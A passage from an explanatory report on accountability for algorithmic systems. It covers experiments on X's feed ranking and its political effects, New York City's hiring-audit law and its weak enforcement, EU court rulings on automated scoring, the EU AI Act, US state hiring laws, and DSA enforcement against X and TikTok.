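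The 2024 reordering experiment has similar limits. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned that it covered a short period during a highly polarised election campaign and included only people who used X in a web browser and agreed to install the extension.

All these experiments on X predate its current ranking system. The company has since replaced its models and weights, so the feed could now push views further to the right, to the left or not at all. Tucker and Allen warn in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that later changes to a platform can invalidate earlier findings. Researchers can use a browser extension to repeat an experiment without the platform's permission, but the company may change the feed again before they publish.

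### Influence without intent

None of these experiments shows that anyone at X wanted to make users more conservative. In the Spanish collection of expert comments, the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi interprets the 2023 results as a by-product of ranking by engagement, because the most engaging political posts happened to be more conservative. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-leaning politicians before Musk bought the company.

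*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) analysed posts by 436 German politicians and what X would show someone who followed comparable leaders from every party in parliament. The default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party. Engagement contributed to this, but so did unknown factors related to party. These could include a deliberate boost or other things the researchers did not measure, such as how long people spend reading a post.

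Proving that a platform meant to favor one side would require different evidence, such as an internal instruction or a rule that treats one party's accounts differently. But even if a political tilt began by accident, the platform's owner can choose whether to correct it once researchers have published its direction. An owner who leaves it in place because he likes the result is using his power over the feed, even though no engineer has changed the code.

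The influence on each person is modest, but a platform can apply it to many people at once. If a million active users switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one and reacted like the participants in 2023, about 55,000 more of them would call the Trump investigations unacceptable. The philosopher Belén Laspra, another of the Spanish centre's experts, cites a survey suggesting that 54 to 55 million American adults use X. The 2023 effect can't be applied to all of them, because most participants were already on the ranked feed and many Americans use X only occasionally. Laspra adds that journalists and politicians carry what they see on X into newspapers and parliamentary debates, so the feed may also influence people who never open it.

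For users already on the ranked feed, the reordering experiment is a better guide to what a platform could do next. It changed people's feelings within days, and most did not notice. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about follows, even a temporary change could have lasting effects. A platform could boost a group of accounts for a month and then restore the old weights, and the accounts would keep their new followers. Anyone who inspected the code afterwards would not see that the boost had happened.

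## Audit, explanation and appeal under New York and EU law

An investigator would need a legal right to a platform's records to find out that it had boosted some accounts for a month. EU law gives regulators and some researchers that right. The best-known American law on AI in hiring, New York City's Local Law 144, gives the public only what employers post about themselves.

New York requires employers to commission and publish a yearly statistical test, while the EU gives rights to the people who are scored and lets regulators order changes. New York's approach has been running for more than three years, with poor results, and a large part of the EU's has not started.

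### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city considers a tool covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached.

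An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. If the tool passes or fails people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 55% of men and 44% of women score above it, the women's impact ratio is 44/55, or 0.80.

The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website and notify candidates before using the tool. The notice must list the qualifications the tool assesses and explain how to request another selection process. The city's rules do not require the employer to offer one, although DLA Piper calls this provision a right to opt out. An employer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day.

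The audit leaves out age and disability, so it could not have tested the age claim against Workday. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that employers also don't have to act on the results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. But the published ratio would give rejected applicants useful evidence, especially since December 2025, when New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law.

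The rules also leave auditors largely free to decide how they access the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Auditors may leave out some historical data if the summary discloses this. Suppose a tool passes 50% of men every year, but 35% of women in its first year and 48% in its second, with equal numbers applying each year. The impact ratio is 0.83 for both years together, but 0.96 if the auditor drops the first year.

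Several employers that use the same tool may also rely on one audit of their combined data. This is convenient for vendors, but combined figures can hide gaps in particular jobs, as the pymetrics audits showed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software for these audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, lists the reliability of the data and the choice of groups among the problems they met. Their company, Eticas, sells auditing services, so they stand to gain from stricter rules, but they also know the data better than most critics.

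### How employers could leave themselves out

Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives it, which only the employer knows. Suppose two companies buy the same software, which labels each applicant "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". One rejects everyone labelled "low" and needs an audit. The other tells its recruiters to consider the label alongside experience and education, giving each the same weight. It can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, a public summary or a notice, even if its recruiters never open an application labelled "low".

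An employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it doesn't have to inform the city. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company has broken the law, has decided the law doesn't apply, or doesn't use such software.

The first searches for published audits found very few. For *NYC AI Audit Law*, a report on the law's first weeks, Matt Fleischer-Black of the Cybersecurity Law Report found five companies' audit results with help from lawyers and auditors. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

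Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, so the missing audits don't prove that 95% of them broke the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation. But surveys suggest that most large employers use some AI in hiring, so 18 reports is a very small number. Many employers must have either ignored the law or decided that it didn't cover their use.

They had good reason to think so. An employer that posts an audit pays for it, draws attention to its software and may give a plaintiff evidence. If it posts nothing, it risks a fine only if the city finds out. At the maximum rate, that fine would come to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

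### Enforcement by complaint

For the first two years, the city was unlikely to find out about violations. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement system ineffective.

The department waited for complaints and received hardly any. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline posing as complainants, 75% of their calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one caller who was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Better call routing would solve only part of the problem, because an applicant who never got a notice does not know there is anything to complain about.

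The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department has not fully investigated these potential violations. Researchers and campaigners had already identified all 32 companies as having published an audit, so the department's review covered only employers that were making some effort to comply and left out those that had posted nothing.

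The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had looked where it was unlikely to find any. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. These refusals matter more than the promises because the problem lies with employers that disclose nothing.

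The department has changed a good deal in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. In September Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The same month the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over couriers' pay, not hiring software. The settlement shows that the department can now take on a large technology company, but it is unclear whether the department will look for unaudited hiring tools.

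New York City also relies on its own agencies to declare which AI tools they use, and another state audit criticised this in September 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual list of tools was the longest yet. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how hiring and management tools affect employees.

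### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them similarly seriously. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

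The word "solely" seems to leave as large a loophole as the one in New York's law. A company that produces scores could say that it makes no decisions, and the company that buys them could say that its staff make the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, the agency disclosed only its general method, citing trade secrecy. The German court found that lenders refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and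 the agency would not have to.

This is a broader test than New York's, because a lender can draw strongly on a score without giving it more weight than everything else. It also places responsibility on the company that did the scoring. The same reasoning should apply to hiring, where employers typically reject people whom software such as pymetrics' does not recommend. But a hiring vendor, unlike the credit agency, often handles applicants' data on an employer's instructions, in which case the employer is responsible for upholding their rights.

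An agency might still avoid the ruling through the design of its system. Britain's benefits department hides the risk score from the employee who reviews a flagged request. An EU agency that did the same could argue that the employee cannot draw on a score they never see. The argument would be weaker if a flag also stopped someone's payments, as it did for Dutch parents, because the score alone would then have cost that person money.

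A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned what a person can find out about an automated decision (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she might not pay. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. The company could, for instance, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs her interests against the company's.

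Suppose a CV screen with a threshold of 0.5 gives an applicant 0.46. A useful explanation might be that the model counted three years of relevant experience, and that with five the score would have been 0.53. If she has worked for five years, she has found an error. If she took two years off to look after a child, she has learnt that the career break put her below the threshold, and can ask whether the employer meant to penalise it.

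A right to an explanation reduces the power that gatekeepers gain by withholding their reasons, but only for people who ask. It helps less in hiring than in benefits, because an agency that loses an appeal can pay what it owes, while an employer has usually filled the job by the time a rejected applicant gets an explanation. Each person also sees only their own case, so bias against a group could go undiscovered even if every explanation is accurate.

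### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and regulates them without waiting for an individual to complain. In employment, these include placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. In public benefits, they include systems that assess eligibility or help to grant, cut, withdraw or reclaim payments. It is debatable whether this wording covers systems that only pick claims for investigation, and agencies that run fraud models have a reason to argue that it does not.

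Most of the duties fall on the vendor. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable and sufficiently representative data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to log its operation and allow human oversight. For hiring and benefits systems, the vendor generally checks its own compliance, without an outside auditor. It must also register the system in an EU database.

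Deployers have fewer duties than vendors. They must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it, watch for problems and keep the system's logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or assist a decision about them. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system, which Dutch officials never did for the childcare model. Most private employers are exempt from this assessment. Someone who suffers a serious adverse decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it.

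These rules are harder for an employer to avoid than New York's because they depend on the system's intended use. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow or merely preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. A tool that scores applicants on their experience or behaviour does profile them, so an employer cannot avoid the rules by calling the score one factor among many.

The EU AI Act also lets national authorities order a system off the market if it breaks the rules and the vendor does not correct it. Such an order would stop every deployer in that country from buying the system. New York's law lets the city penalise an employer for using an unaudited tool, but it allows employers to keep using a tool with very poor audit results.

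The duties for hiring and benefits have not been tested. They were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants and claimants must rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law. The Act as adopted also exempts most systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, and gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older ones comply. A benefits agency could therefore run a system it bought before the deadline for years without meeting the new standards.

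### How much influence brings a tool under the law

Other American states have been writing their own hiring rules, which also differ on how much influence software must have before the law applies. The table's state entries come mainly from National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*.

| Law | When it covers a screening tool | Position in late 2026 |
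|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The score replaces or overrules human judgement, or outweighs every other criterion | In force |
| California, civil rights rules | The tool assists the decision in any way | In force since October 2025 |
| California, privacy rules | The tool replaces human decision-making, or substantially does so | Starts in January 2027 |
| Colorado | The tool materially influences the decision | Starts in January 2027, enforcement suspended |
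| Connecticut | The output is a substantial factor in the decision | Main notice duties start in October 2027 |
| EU data protection law | The decision-maker draws strongly on the score | In force |
| EU AI Act | The tool is intended for screening people | Starts in December 2027 |

California's civil rights rules are the hardest to avoid. They forbid employers to use automated systems that discriminate unlawfully, whether directly or through their effects. No rule requires bias testing, but employers have a reason to do it because their testing, or the lack of it, can be used as evidence in a discrimination case. Employers must also keep the records for four years, according to Mondaq's *New Regulations Restricting AI Use In Employment Decisions*. This could make it easier for future plaintiffs to find out who was scored, which the Workday plaintiffs had trouble doing.

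California's privacy rules will add notice, access to information about the tool and a right to opt out, though employers can limit the opt-out, as Mondaq's *AI In Hiring* explains. The rules apply only where software largely takes over the decision, so a recruiter's involvement may be enough to avoid them. The state also enacted the No Robo Bosses Act in September 2026, which takes effect next July. The act requires a person to corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision that rests mainly on an automated system, but it doesn't protect people who are rejected for a job.

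Colorado weakened its rules before they took effect. Its 2024 law would have required employers to assess their systems' risks and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed the law, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* reports that the governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May.

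The replacement law drops the general duty of care and focuses on the individual. According to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), employers will have to give notice before they use the tool, explain an adverse decision in plain language within 30 days, and give the individual a chance to correct the data and have a person reconsider the decision. These protections come close to those in the GDPR and go well beyond the notice New York requires. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a company may get 60 days to fix a violation first. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court has suspended enforcement until it rules on a request from xAI. The company can file that request up to 28 days after the state finishes its detailed rules.

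Connecticut has gone furthest towards requiring only notice. Employers will have to name the product they use and describe the data it analyses. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that earlier versions of the bill would also have made employers give the main reasons for a rejection, but legislators removed that requirement. Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect on hiring, but it has postponed the rules on how employers must tell people they are using AI.

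### What EU regulators can demand of a feed

The EU regulates social media mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess each year whether their services, including their ranking systems, create serious risks, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or mental health. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. They must also offer a version of each recommended feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

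That option lets readers leave the default feed, but it does very little for authors because most readers stay with the default. Leaving also may not undo the effects the default has already had. In the 2023 experiment, people who left X's ranked feed did not change their political views.

If a platform removes a social media post, or demotes it because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the author has a different right. The platform must tell them why and whether software was involved. The author can complain to the platform for free, and then go to an independent dispute body, though the platform doesn't have to accept that body's decision. These rules cover many of X's visibility labels, but not a post that ranks low because the model predicts readers will ignore it. Platforms control people's reach mostly through this ordinary ranking, and they don't have to tell an individual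 author why a post ranked where it did. They only have to describe, in general terms, the main factors their feeds use.

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the DSA. The decision ended the first part of an investigation that had opened almost two years earlier, as Bellissens reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission found three breaches: X's blue checkmark misled users, its public archive of adverts did not work properly, and X obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

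The case touched on ranking only indirectly. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, shows that the Commission looked at how paying subscribers' replies gain visibility, which in effect lets them pay for reach, as part of its argument that the checkmark no longer meant what users thought. The Commission also calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for the mark, too little time to verify anyone's identity.

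Fabbri also notes that the Commission addressed its decision to Musk himself, as well as to X's Irish company and two holding companies, because he controls all three companies. An American employer's bias audit, by contrast, does not examine who controls the vendor.

Outsiders learnt these details only because Republicans in the US House of Representatives released the decision in January 2026, as part of their campaign against European regulation. The Commission had not published it. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, asked why it still had not. Part of the answer was that publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. That is a poor reason for secrecy under a law meant to make platforms more open. The secrecy also let critics call the fine censorship, although the breaches concerned a badge, an archive and access to data.

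In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for adverts and researchers' access. X promised to process researchers' applications faster, charge them nothing and stop banning them from collecting public posts automatically. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. The Commission clarified some points and gave X six months to make the changes, which an outside auditor will then check. By then, more than three years will have passed since the investigation opened.

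In a newer case about ranking, the Commission reached the preliminary view on 6 November 2026 that TikTok's feed breaks the law by leading users down "rabbit holes", in which it shows more and more videos about sadness or body image to someone who lingers on them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Commission also faults TikTok's assessment of this risk and its efforts to reduce it. TikTok can still respond, and the Commission may change its mind. If it upholds its view, it could require changes to the feed itself, which no individual complaint could achieve. The case concerns harm to viewers and does not address whether a platform favours its owner's friends.

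Researchers might uncover such favouritism. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request unpublished data from platforms to study serious risks in the EU. This access may be the DSA's most important tool against hidden leverage. The data could help settle whether X changed how it ranked Musk's posts in July 2024.

### Ten employers and no common record

Hiring has no equivalent of that right, so Bommasani and colleagues depended on pymetrics agreeing to share its records. They want policymakers to create new ways to do independent research, and cite Local Law 144 and the AI Act as examples of emerging hiring policy.

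Under New York's current rules, an applicant rejected by ten employers using the same vendor's software could receive ten notices and find ten satisfactory audits. In the EU, the applicant could obtain ten explanations and ask ten different people to reconsider. Neither set of rules requires anyone to find out how many other applicants all ten employers rejected. The audits would not show this because they compare groups and do not track individuals.

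A regulator could not easily look up how many employers depend on a vendor. The EU AI Act's database will list high-risk products and the public bodies that use them, but private employers do not have to register, so the entry for a CV-screening tool will look the same whether five companies use it or 5,000. The vendor will have to monitor how its system performs after it is sold, which could bring together evidence from many customers, but the Act doesn't require it to check whether those customers are all rejecting the same people.

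The Act does take reach into account for general-purpose models. When the Commission decides which of them pose "systemic risk", one factor it can consider is whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them and reduce serious risks. It is far from clear that a model's slight preference for some job applicants over others would count as a serious risk, even if it affected hiring at thousands of employers.

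Concentration is easier to address under the DSA because a single company runs each feed. A regulator that examines X has examined the system that ranks posts for all of its users. Benefits are similar, since one agency may decide everyone's claims. In hiring, a vendor's influence is spread over hundreds of employers, each of which may be too small to interest a regulator. EU law applies different rules to a platform once it reaches 45 million people a month, but there is no similar threshold for a hiring vendor, however many applicants it screens.
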